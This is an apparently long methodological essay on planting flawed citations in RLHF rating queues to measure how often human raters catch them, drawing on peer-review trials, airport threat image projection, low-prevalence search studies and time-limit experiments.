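Raters should not be able to spot a planted citation without judging it. For example, if the policy writes out authors' full names and the editor uses initials, a rater may notice the difference. Irons and colleagues had an AI model write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and level of detail.

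Dead links are trickier, because invented references often have them naturally. Removing all dead links would make Level 1 plants unrealistically hard to catch, but if only plants have dead links, raters will soon learn to look for them. The team should check links throughout the queue and give plants dead links about as often as natural flaws of the same type have them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a tool that can help, which uses an internet archive to distinguish pages that have disappeared from pages that never existed.

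Editing may also leave traces that nobody anticipated. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) used an AI model to write valid arguments for testing fallacy detectors. They had the same model write a comparison set in the same way, changing only the type of reasoning, so any trace of AI writing would appear in both sets. A rating team can similarly replace some sound citations with other sound ones that experts have verified. If raters flag these replacements more often than untouched sound citations, they are probably reacting to the editing.

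### Mixing and assigning

Unaltered citations need the same expert checking as plants before they are used as clean controls. Leung and colleagues left about 40% of claims unaltered, but in their final labels, only 18.4% of citations supported their claims, so many of the unaltered citations must have been flawed too.

If the controls are all obviously sound, the false-alarm rate may look too low. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in a standard dataset, but 58.9% of valid arguments that used the same pattern of reasoning as a fallacy. Some controls should therefore be sound citations that look doubtful, such as a paper that includes a good nap experiment but doesn't mention naps in its title. These would show whether raters can tell a suspicious-looking citation from a bad one. The team should leave these controls out of the prevalence calculation,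 which needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary sound citations.

Plants should make up a small share of the queue, because human raters would notice if most of the citations were flawed. A test set for software can consist mostly of flaws, as *CiteCheck* (2026) does, with 626 flawed citations out of 982. In the running example, adding 400 plants and 400 clean controls to 10,000 ordinary citations raises the prevalence of flaws from 11.7% to about 14.5%, an increase that raters probably would not notice.

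Software should then assign plants at random to raters and to positions in their queues. Managers who assign plants themselves may send more to the raters they distrust, or insert them all on Monday morning. An especially informative design gives the altered answer to half the raters and the original to the other half. The two versions differ only in one citation, so a difference in flag rates beyond chance must come from that citation.

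### Scoring the verdicts

For each planted citation, the team records whether the rater flagged it, the reason she gave, and whether she opened the source. *Tampered ML* sorts AI models' reasons with a scheme that is also useful for human raters. A rater can identify the planted flaw, point to the right element for the wrong reason, identify a different but genuine flaw, or find nothing. The third category matters for human raters because the editor and experts may have overlooked a flaw, and a rater who finds it deserves credit.

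Software can do much of the sorting. The automatic scoring in *FLAWS* matched the human verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where the two annotators agreed. But it scored answers from models, so a team should check a sample of human raters' reasons by hand before relying on it.

The results from a rating queue need to include careless raters, because approving a citation without opening the source is one of the failures that planted citations are meant to measure. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who did not open the supporting text or who finished an article in under 30 seconds. That made sense for their study, which compared different kinds of supporting text.

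Singh and colleagues planted fallacies, rather than citations, in a small human annotation study. Three annotators judged whether 72 AI-written arguments were valid, with eight known fallacies planted among them. They caught seven, seven and six of the eight. On a second task, three other annotators caught six, four and six of six. On a third, two more caught four and five of six. Overall, annotators caught the planted fallacy in 45 of 54 judgments, or 83%.

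Raters checking citations would probably do worse than these annotators, who did not have to look anything up. On the first two tasks, the annotators saw the type of reasoning each argument was supposed to use. On the first, they also saw the question the argument had to answer, such as whether a cited expert was really an expert.

### Keeping plants out of the training data

Singh and colleagues left the planted fallacies out of all their results. A team doing RLHF similarly needs to leave planted citations out of the reward model's training data. With 400 plants and a 65% detection rate, raters approve 140 planted citations. In the earlier example, they also approve about 408 natural flawed citations, so leaving the plants in would increase the number of approved flawed citations in the training data by about a third.

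The simplest way to keep planted citations out of training data is to tag each one when an editor makes it and remove all tagged items before training, whatever the raters decided. As a related precaution, *Tampered ML* includes a canary string in its released files. Developers can use this distinctive text to check whether the files have leaked into training data.

Instead of removing the plants, the team could relabel them. It knows the original answer is better than the altered one, so it could train the reward model to prefer the original. This provides accurate training examples without extra work, but the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from them. If it cannot read the sources, it can detect only that the altered answer cites Osei and the original cites someone else. It could learn to penalize citations of Osei, or to recognize the editor's habits. Removal is therefore safer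 unless the reward model can read the cited passages. Even then, the team should hold back some plants to test the reward model.

### Fairness to raters

The experts who check planted citations are sometimes wrong, and their mistakes lower the scores of the most careful raters. Suppose that only 86% of plants are really flawed, as *Tampered ML* estimates for its own items. A perfect rater would approve the other 14% and score 86%. Raters who catch 65% of real flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound citations would score about 57%. The team should let raters contest a result, and no rater should lose pay over a single plant. New experts should review any plant that the best raters approve. The team should not delete such plants without review, because some have real flaws that everyone missed.

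Raters would learn most if they heard about each miss immediately, but they would also learn to recognize plants, as crowd workers do with test items, and could tell their colleagues what to look for. The annotators in *VeriTrail* received detailed feedback after a screening test and again after their first batch. A rating team could give immediate feedback on training items that it never uses for measurement. For the hidden plants, it could report each rater's results monthly, with examples it has retired from the queue.

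Hidden tests raise a question of consent because they involve some deception and raters may depend on the work for their income. Researchers usually handle this by telling participants something beforehand, afterwards, or both. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge arguments, participants learned before starting that they would see two attention checks and how they would receive their pay. Singh and colleagues' annotators were unpaid volunteers who consented to take part, but those on the first task did not know what the study was testing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants learned in a debriefing that the AI answers they had seen might be inaccurate.

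A rating team can tell raters in advance that some items are tests, what the results are for and how to contest the results, without revealing which items are tests. This notice may make raters more careful, but as long as they cannot recognize the plants, they should be more careful with ordinary citations too. The detection rate then applies to the queue as it operates. Afterwards, the team should also tell raters about any false claims an editor planted, especially on subjects such as health.

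Advance notice only partly solves the problem, since a rater who needs the job is not entirely free to refuse. Even with advance notice, a rater paid per item loses money by spending ten minutes searching for a paper that an editor invented, and would earn more by approving the citation at a glance. Paying raters for their time, including time spent on plants, would remove this penalty. Irons and colleagues paid their participants at a rate of $12 an hour.

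## Planted errors in journal review, airport screening and crowd work

Journals, airports and crowdwork platforms have long planted errors in people's work to see which ones go unnoticed. Few if any of those errors were flawed citations, so a rating team can't use the results to estimate what share of bad citations its own raters will catch. The results are more useful for learning what raises or lowers detection rates.

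### Journal reviewers

The largest trial took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers were assigned the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. The error they caught most often was a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

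Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only temporarily. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the trial, compared reviewers who attended a one-day workshop, reviewers who worked through a training package at home, and an untrained group. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average, the home-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the medical evidence up to 2022, found no other trial that measured error detection and rated the certainty of its result as low.

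Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All the papers deserved rejection, but because the trial included no sound papers as controls, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from reviewers complaining more.

The reviewers varied a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of the three averages, 2.58. If all reviewers were equally good and found each error independently, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. The variance is therefore about twice what chance would produce, which corresponds to a within-reviewer correlation of

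$$\rho = \frac{1.9^2 / 1.84 - 1}{9 - 1} \approx 0.12$$

where 1.84 is the variance expected by chance. The example of 40 raters assumed a correlation of 0.11, so that assumption was at least realistic for one group of trained people looking for planted errors.

Several things could have pushed the *BMJ* results up or down. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Fewer than half of those approached took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Others searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers concluded that the work must be good, but others realized that someone had corrupted it and looked harder. A rating team can avoid this last problem by altering the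 policy's own unpublished answers.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted ten major errors in a manuscript about an invented trial of a migraine drug and sent it to all 262 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who returned a review missed about two thirds of the major errors. Those who recommended acceptance found 17% of them, while those who recommended rejection found 39%.

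In that trial, which *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* also cites, 68% of reviewers did not realize that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. This is the trial's most relevant result because a citation that does not support its claim has the same defect.

In another trial from 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded mentioned about two on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no clear difference.

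Smaller errors seem even easier to miss. Okike and colleagues sent an invented paper with five subtle errors to 119 reviewers at an orthopedics journal, and told about half of them that well-known scientists had written it. Reviewers in both groups found fewer than one error on average, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016). Those who saw the famous names were 19 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance, but found about as many errors as the others. Approval can therefore change without a change in detection, which is another reason to ask raters for explicit flags.

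Emerson and colleagues (2010) found that a paper's conclusion can affect how many errors reviewers find. They wrote two versions of an invented trial of antibiotics, with the same methods section and the same five errors. In the positive version, one treatment worked better than the other, and in the no-difference version, the two worked equally well. Among 210 reviewers, those who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors, and those who read the no-difference version found 0.85. Reviewers who read the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score.

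The reviewers in that trial knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year and that they could opt out, according to Science News' *Journal bias*, which covered the congress where the team presented its results. Nobody told them which manuscript it was. A rating team could give similar notice, though it did not make these reviewers very vigilant. The same article describes an older Scandinavian study in which reviewers missed planted errors more often when a paper was in English than when it was in their own language.

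If raters behave similarly, they will check a citation less carefully when they like the claim. A team that plants flaws mainly in dull or doubtful answers would then overestimate how often raters catch flaws in the answers they find most persuasive. The team should plant flaws in both kinds of answer and compare the detection rates.

None of these trials gives a usable detection rate for flawed references. The errors in the two *BMJ* trials concerned study design, analysis and interpretation. The headline results of the two orthopedic trials are totals across all five errors, so even if one or two of the errors were faulty references, the totals don't show how often reviewers caught those.

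Reviewers also write open-ended reports and don't have to give a verdict on every sentence. Okike suggested that they may have been thinking about larger issues rather than small errors. A rater who has to judge each citation has a more focused job, and might do considerably better for that reason alone.

### Threat image projection

Airport screening is closer to a rating queue, because screeners make a separate decision about every bag. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts an artificial threat into some of the X-ray images, usually by adding a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a few seconds to decide whether to stop the bag. She then sees a message that the threat was artificial or, if she let the bag through, that she missed one. The system logs the result under her name.

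A TIP record gives the detection rate directly, but the false-alarm rate is harder to get. When a screener stops a bag with no artificial threat in it, the bag may contain a real prohibited item or something that reasonably looked like one. Rating teams can avoid this problem by including control citations already known to be sound.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined whether these records are good enough to judge individuals. They recommend pooling results over time, because a screener sees too few artificial threats in a short period for a reliable score. They also recommend a large, representative library of threats. Some threats are much harder to see than others, depending on the object, its angle, what covers it and how cluttered the bag is. A screener who gets several knives edge-on will look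 worse than an equally good colleague who gets pistols from the side.

The same thing can happen with citations if one rater gets mostly non-supporting plants and another gets mostly fabricated ones. Random assignment makes this fair on average, but with ten plants per rater, the mixes can still differ widely by chance. If the team wants to compare individuals, it should give each rater the same mix of flaw types and difficulty.

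There is much less evidence on whether TIP scores predict detection of real threats. Screeners almost never encounter real bombs, so researchers can't simply compare each screener's TIP score with her record of catching them. No published study seems to have made that comparison.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate how realistic a sample of TIP images looked. About a third had visible artifacts or showed an unrealistic scenario. A screener can learn to spot artifacts, and her score would then partly measure her experience with TIP. But two thirds of the images looked fine, so the scores probably don't measure only experience with TIP.

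Covert tests, in which an undercover tester carries a prohibited item through a checkpoint, are more realistic. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at US airports. Some of the failures happened at body scanners and during pat-downs, so the 96% failure rate is not the miss rate of X-ray screeners. But it does show that a good score on one step is weak evidence that the whole process works. A rating team could run an equivalent test by following a few planted citations through to the step where software removes them from the training data, to see whether a flag changes the preference that the reward model would have learned from.

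Rating teams are better placed than airports here, because bad citations, unlike bombs, are common enough for an expert spot check to find some.

### When flaws are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

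*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reported later experiments with simulated baggage. When targets were rare, volunteers missed a larger share of them but also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. This showed that the increase in misses came mostly from a change in the decision threshold.

Experienced readers also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary work of a breast screening clinic. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that cancer stayed rare overall. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic's ordinary work, compared with 12% when the same 100 images were read as a separate set, where cancer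 was common. The planted cancers were real, so crude fakes can't explain the difference.

Habit may explain part of the effect. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The volunteers had apparently seen many of the targets just after pressing "no" by habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that corrections helped much less with harder images that resembled baggage. An undo button is easy to add, so a rating team might as well provide one.

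These studies concern images rather than citations, but a threshold that depends on prevalence makes sense for any judgment. If hardly any citations are bad, a vague suspicion about one of them is probably wrong. A rater who wants to make as few costly mistakes as possible should therefore demand more evidence before flagging. In the bell-curve model, if prevalence rises from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, the ideal threshold falls by

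$$\frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{\pi_2 (1-\pi_1)}{\pi_1 (1-\pi_2)}$$

standard deviations, provided that the costs of a miss and a false alarm stay the same.

In the running example, raters catch 65% of plants with 5% false alarms, and adding the plants and clean controls has raised the prevalence of flaws from 11.7% to 14.5%. If raters adjusted ideally to prevalence, they would catch about 60% of flaws without the plants, with about 4% false alarms. The measurement may therefore have raised the detection rate by up to five percentage points. If the team planted enough flaws to raise prevalence to 30%, the same raters would catch about 80%, with 12% false alarms.

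Real raters probably adjust their thresholds less than this, because people in such experiments usually adjust less than would be ideal. A rater who gets no feedback also knows only how many flaws she has noticed, not how many there were. The formula gives a rough idea of how large the problem could be.

This also applies when the policy improves. Suppose that after more training only 3% of ordinary citations are flawed, and the number of plants stays the same. The overall prevalence of flaws falls to about 6.5%, and the ideal rater's detection rate drops from 65% to about 48%. Detection drops only because flaws are rarer, but a team that looked only at the detection rate might conclude that the newer policy had learned to write more deceptive citations.

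Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare, an effect the bell-curve model leaves out. A rater checking a citation may give up without opening the source. She then has less information, so her sensitivity falls along with her detection rate. Recording whether she opened the source helps to distinguish this from a stricter threshold.

### Limiting the effect of the plants

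The simplest precaution is to keep planted citations at a small, constant share of the queue. But if that share is 1%, raters must review 37,000 citations per period to encounter the 370 plants needed to notice a ten-point drop in detection. Many teams would have to accept a higher share or wait longer.

False alarms on clean controls can reveal a large shift in the threshold. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12% along with detection, about 250 controls per period give a good chance of noticing it. A shift from 5% to 4%, like the one in the running example, would take about 6,700. Clean controls can therefore help reveal when far too many flaws are being planted, but they are a poor way to measure a small effect.

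A randomized experiment is the most direct way to measure how the share of plants affects detection. The team could randomly assign raters to queues with 1%, 4% or 10% plants, without telling them which. If detection is about the same in all three groups, the team can use a higher share and get its answers sooner. If detection rises with the share of plants, the team can use the trend to estimate what detection would be with none. The 1% group will take a long time to produce enough data, but the team only needs to run the experiment occasionally.

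Some teams may prefer to use the effect rather than avoid it. In the 2007 baggage experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept volunteers' thresholds lower during later periods when targets were rare. A rating team could do the same with a few minutes of training items at the start of a shift. This should help raters catch natural flaws as well as plants, but it would also produce more false alarms. The measured detection rate would then describe raters who get this practice, and it might not last if the practice stopped.

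A team that tests its raters on a special batch in which half the citations are bad should not treat the result as the detection rate for everyday work. The mammogram study suggests that such a test could make raters look much better than they are.

### Gold questions

Crowdwork platforms, which divide large jobs into small tasks for many online workers, use planted items mainly to decide which workers to trust. These items, called gold questions, are tasks whose answers the employer already knows. Workers often have to pass a set of gold questions to start a job, and then meet more hidden among the ordinary tasks. Those who get too many wrong lose access to the job.

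Writing gold questions by hand is slow, and workers who see the same ones repeatedly will remember them. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson et al., 2011) describes a system at the company CrowdFlower that generates gold questions automatically by adding errors to correct data, using the kinds of errors that workers often miss. Workers who fail a question get an explanation of what they overlooked. The system reduced manual work and improved the results. This is much like altering a sound citation, except that CrowdFlower used the questions to train and screen workers as well as for measurement.

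Gold questions usually have clear answers, because a worker who loses access over an ambiguous one can fairly complain. This makes them good for catching people who click at random, but a worker can pass them all and still miss most subtle errors. A high score therefore doesn't show that a worker will catch citations that don't support their claims.

Workers can also cheat by working together. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool information about the tasks they have seen. An employer has a limited number of gold questions and shows each one to many workers, but shows an ordinary task to only a few, so a task that many workers have seen is probably gold. The researchers tested the method on data from a real platform and designed it to work even when the employer randomizes the questions or generates them automatically.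 They showed that the attack is feasible but did not show that workers commonly use it.

Raters could do something similar without any software. Suppose each of 40 raters gets ten plants from a pool of 20, and each ordinary citation goes to only one rater. Two raters who compare notes will have about five plants in common and no ordinary citations, so any citation they both remember is a plant. If there were 400 different plants, each used once, the two raters would have no citations in common.

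Making 400 good plants takes a lot of work, so a team may have to reuse some. It can then reuse clean controls equally often and send some ordinary citations to several raters, so that recognizing a repeated item doesn't reveal that its citation is bad. If few ordinary citations are repeated, raters may still guess that a repeated item is a test and check it more carefully than usual, which would inflate the detection rate. The team can look for this by comparing detection rates for new plants and plants that have been in use for a month. If raters catch the old ones much more often, they have probably been telling each other about them.

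### Evidence outside the item

All this work differs from citation checking mainly in where the evidence is. An airport screener has only the X-ray image to judge, and a reader who knew enough about methods could see most of the errors in the journal trials in the manuscript itself. A rater may read an answer carefully and still have no way to tell that a citation is bad, because the flaw only shows when she compares the answer with a source.

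Peer reviewers rarely read every cited paper to check for citation errors. The SGEM (2025), an emergency medicine podcast and blog, argues that it would be unreasonable to ask them to do so for 40, 80 or 150 papers. Checking an answer that cites five sources is more manageable, but only if the rater has time to open them.

This makes the detection rates from journals and airports poor predictors of how many flawed citations raters will catch. A rater might catch far more than 30% of fabricated citations, because looking up a title takes less expertise than criticizing a trial's design. But she might catch far fewer of the citations that don't support the claim if she relies on the answer's description of the source. The threshold effect and the problem of recognizable test items are more likely to apply to citation checking, since neither depends on where the evidence is. Any rater can become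 less suspicious after a hundred sound citations or remember a citation she has seen before.

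## How time and source checking affect detection

A time limit can lower detection in three ways. The rater may never open the source, may read too little of it to find the flaw, or may run out of time while still unsure and approve the citation anyway. Each problem has a different remedy, so a rating team needs to know which one it has.

### A three-minute budget

Suppose that looking up a source typically takes one minute, and that reading it closely enough to judge support takes another six. A rater with three minutes can discover that a fabricated source doesn't exist and have two minutes to spare. With a non-supporting citation, those two minutes cover only a third of the reading. (An RLHF experiment discussed in a later section also used a three-minute limit.)

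Times vary, of course. If half of lookups take less than a minute and 97% take less than three, and reading times vary in the same proportion, raters could finish these shares of their checks:

| Time limit | Fabricated citations | Non-supporting citations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 3 minutes | 97% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 20 minutes | nearly 100% | 97% |

A tight time limit makes the mix of plants matter even more. In the earlier example, fabricated citations made up half the plants but only 20% of natural flaws. If misattributed citations take as long to check as non-supporting ones, raters with three minutes could finish checking about 50% of the plants but only 22% of the natural flaws.

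The detection rate also depends on what raters do when they haven't finished. Suppose they flag one in twenty of the citations they couldn't finish checking. With a three-minute limit, they would flag about 8% of non-supporting citations and 5% of sound ones. If a manager then tells them to be stricter and they flag half of their unfinished checks, detection jumps to 52%, but false alarms jump to 48%. They have read no more than before. (In practice, sound citations may be quicker to check, because a rater can stop at the supporting passage. To rule out support, she may have to read to the end.)

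Checking time depends on how the answer uses its source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) measured how long people took to verify sentences with citations. Rewording a quotation as a paraphrase added more than 40% to the time, and some answers that departed further from the source's wording took up to three times as long as quotations. One system also averaged about three citations per cited sentence, so a rater could have to open three sources to check one sentence. If a policy starts to paraphrase more during training, raters will need more time per sentence, and a fixed time limit will become tighter.

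### Whether people open sources

People often judge an answer without looking at its sources, even when they have no deadline. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, with no instructions about the references. Participants used the references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were still above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and raters whose job is to check citations would presumably open more of them. Hovering was consistently more common than clicking, so detection studies need to record the two separately.

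Time spent on an answer is a poor substitute for a record of the sources a rater opened. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), some participants used an AI model that asked clarifying questions before answering. On average, they spent 55.0 seconds reviewing each answer and opened 1.1 sources, compared with 80.7 seconds and 1.6 sources for participants whose model asked no questions. Both averages were about a third lower with the clarifying model, but only the difference in time was statistically significant. The number of sources opened varied a lot, so an experiment that measures it needs a fairly large sample.

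### Trust in answers with bad citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations increase trust even when they are irrelevant. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. The citations were either top search results for the text of the answer or random links taken from other participants' questions.

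Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. The 0.13-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two estimates behind it, each about 0.09. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

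Participants rarely checked citations, which in this study meant hovering over a citation's number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one. People who saw five citations were more likely to check at least once than people who saw one (59 of 101 versus 24 of 96). A web address can show that a link leads to an unrelated site, but not whether a relevant paper supports the claim.

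Checking was associated with lower trust, with each additional point of trust predicting a value 0.058 lower on the study's measure of checking (standard error 0.010). Answers with random citations that participants checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations.

This doesn't prove that checking lowers trust. Participants chose when to check, and people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt. Ding and colleagues expected this, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A difficult question could also lower trust and make checking more likely. To find out whether checking changes trust, researchers would have to choose at random which answers people check. Participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions,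 which is some evidence against a large effect.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults, that included planted bad links. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale.

For some answers, Li and Aral replaced one good reference with a bad one, which was a broken link for five questions and an irrelevant page for two. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.05 points to a gain of about 0.01, so a bad reference removed at most about half of the trust that references had added. For irrelevant pages alone, the interval runs from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.12, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

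On average, references led people to spend about six seconds longer on each page, so a few participants may have read a source properly, but most can't have. The extra time came mainly in the first three questions. Ding and colleagues found no such decline in checking over their ten questions. Trust was not significantly lower when the first answer contained a bad link, although Li and Aral expected people to be most likely to notice one there, when they were paying the most attention.

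Preference data suggest the same thing, though they are correlational and concern naturally occurring flaws. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, people favored answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209), and citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. In many of the irrelevant citations, the source was loosely related to the claim or the claim went subtly beyond the source. A reader in a hurry would easily miss such flaws.

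None of these three studies measured detection, because none asked people whether a citation was bad. A person can notice a broken link and still trust the answer because she already knows it's right. If noticing a bad link lowers trust by one point, Li and Aral's result would mean that at most about 5% of people noticed. If noticing lowers trust by only a tenth of a point, almost half could have noticed.

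### Experiments with time limits

Experiments on news come closer to measuring detection, and two of them varied the time limit at random. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news items to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. An AI model had planted false information in some items. On randomly chosen occasions, participants had only seven seconds to read the item, but they always had unlimited time to judge it, so the limit affected how much they could read but didn't rush their decision.

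On a five-point scale, participants rated false items as 0.22 points more accurate when their reading time was limited, while their ratings of true items hardly changed. False items scored 1.09 points lower than true ones without the limit and 0.82 points lower with it, a drop of about a quarter in the gap. If the same happens with citations, raters who skim will miss more flaws without raising more false alarms, so the false-alarm rate on clean controls would not reveal the problem.

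An earlier experiment, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), limited the time people had to decide whether a headline was true. Its 760 participants judged published headlines, half of which fact-checkers had found to be false. One group had six seconds to answer and the other had no limit. The limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and sensitivity ($d'$) from 1.44 to 1.17, but did not noticeably change people's overall tendency to call headlines true or false.

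The effect was small, but the study applied only mild time pressure. In a pilot without a limit, the median response took 6.9 seconds, so a six-second limit cut less than a second from the typical response. A three-minute limit on a check that takes seven minutes is much more severe. The finding that participants' decision threshold stayed the same may also not apply to raters, because participants saw equal numbers of true and false headlines and earned a bonus for each correct answer. A rater who rarely sees a bad citation and has to justify every flag has more reason to approve when time runs out.

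Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used longer time limits and a task more like source checking in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a water contamination case and write a recommendation. Some had help from an AI model. Afterwards, they all rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and position on the case. Those with 30 minutes generally did better.

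Participants who said they had not read a document received no credit for rating it. People with more time may therefore have done better because they read more of the documents, judged them better, or both. The groups may also have differed from the start. Zhi and colleagues clearly describe random assignment to AI access but not to the time limits, and people in the longer version received $8 instead of $4.

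People may also stop checking well before the time limit. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues gave 63 students up to two minutes to decide whether an AI model's answer to a math or reading question was correct. Half the answers contained natural errors. One group saw the answers with colored highlights linking statements to facts in the question, and the other saw them without highlights.

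| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | 15.5% | 21.2% |

Highlights made the students faster and more willing to approve. They also seem to have made the students slightly worse at telling correct from incorrect, since $d'$ was about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without. The average time in both groups was well below two minutes, so most students could have kept checking but chose not to. If citations reassure raters as the highlights reassured these students, a longer limit alone may not help much. But the highlights pointed to facts already on the screen, whereas raters still have to open a cited source.

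### Measuring detection under different limits

Researchers still need to test raters on planted citations under randomly chosen time limits and record whether they open each source. The limits need to be independent of the answers so that the effects of reading time can be separated from those of answer length. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how well people spot errors in AI answers, could not separate them because longer answers also took longer to read.

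The experiment could give raters one, three or ten minutes per citation. Each time limit would include planted citations that are fabricated, misattributed or don't support the claim. Raters would look up the source themselves for a random half of the citations. For the other half, software would look it up and show them either the paper or the failed search. This makes 18 combinations of time limit, flaw type and lookup method.

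Each rater would judge one plant from each combination and 54 clean controls, or 72 citations in total. With 80 raters, each combination would have 80 plants, enough for about an 80% chance of noticing a rise in detection from 20% to 40%. A rater who used all the allotted time would take 5.6 hours.

Every rater would work under all three time limits, so a few careless raters couldn't make one limit look worse than another. The software should group citations with the same limit into blocks so that raters can settle into a pace. It should put the blocks in random order, because otherwise fatigue or improvement with practice (discussed in the next section) could look like an effect of time. Raters should receive hourly pay so that nobody gains by finishing early.

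For each citation, the software would log when the rater opened the source, how long it stayed on screen, how far she scrolled and when she gave her verdict. She would mark the citation as sound, flawed or unsure, and if unsure she would also have to choose whether to approve it. These records would separate the three effects of a time limit. The log would show whether raters with less time open fewer sources, and whether they scroll through less of the ones they open, which would mean they are running out of reading time. Their choices on the citations marked "unsure" would show which way they lean when they can't tell.

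The team should estimate the benefit of opening a source from the random lookups, because the rater's suspicions had no influence on which sources the software opened. Comparing citations that raters opened with those they didn't would be less fair, because raters open the ones that look suspicious. The study by Ding and colleagues has the same problem.

If the invented time budget is about right, detection of fabricated citations should improve mostly as the limit rises from one minute to three, and detection of non-supporting citations as it rises from three to ten. If raters open the sources and use the full ten minutes but still miss most non-supporting citations, they probably need training in how to judge support, or a pointer to the relevant passage. If they give their verdicts after two minutes whatever the limit, extra time would not help.

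Because a quarter of the citations would be flawed, raters would probably catch a larger share of the flaws than they would in everyday work. The differences in detection between time limits are more likely to hold there. The team could confirm them by testing two of the limits in the ordinary queue, with flawed citations planted at the usual rate.

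## How AI assistance changes what raters catch

An AI model can help a rater who has three minutes for a check that takes seven. It can look up the source, find the relevant passage and point out possible flaws, leaving her only the judgment. But this also directs her attention, and she may check everything else less carefully. The main experiments on AI assistance used planted flaws in summaries and computer code, and natural errors in factual claims, rather than planted citations.

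### Early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers recorded each flaw. Other raters then listed every problem they could find. Some saw up to eight criticisms from an AI model, called a critic, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

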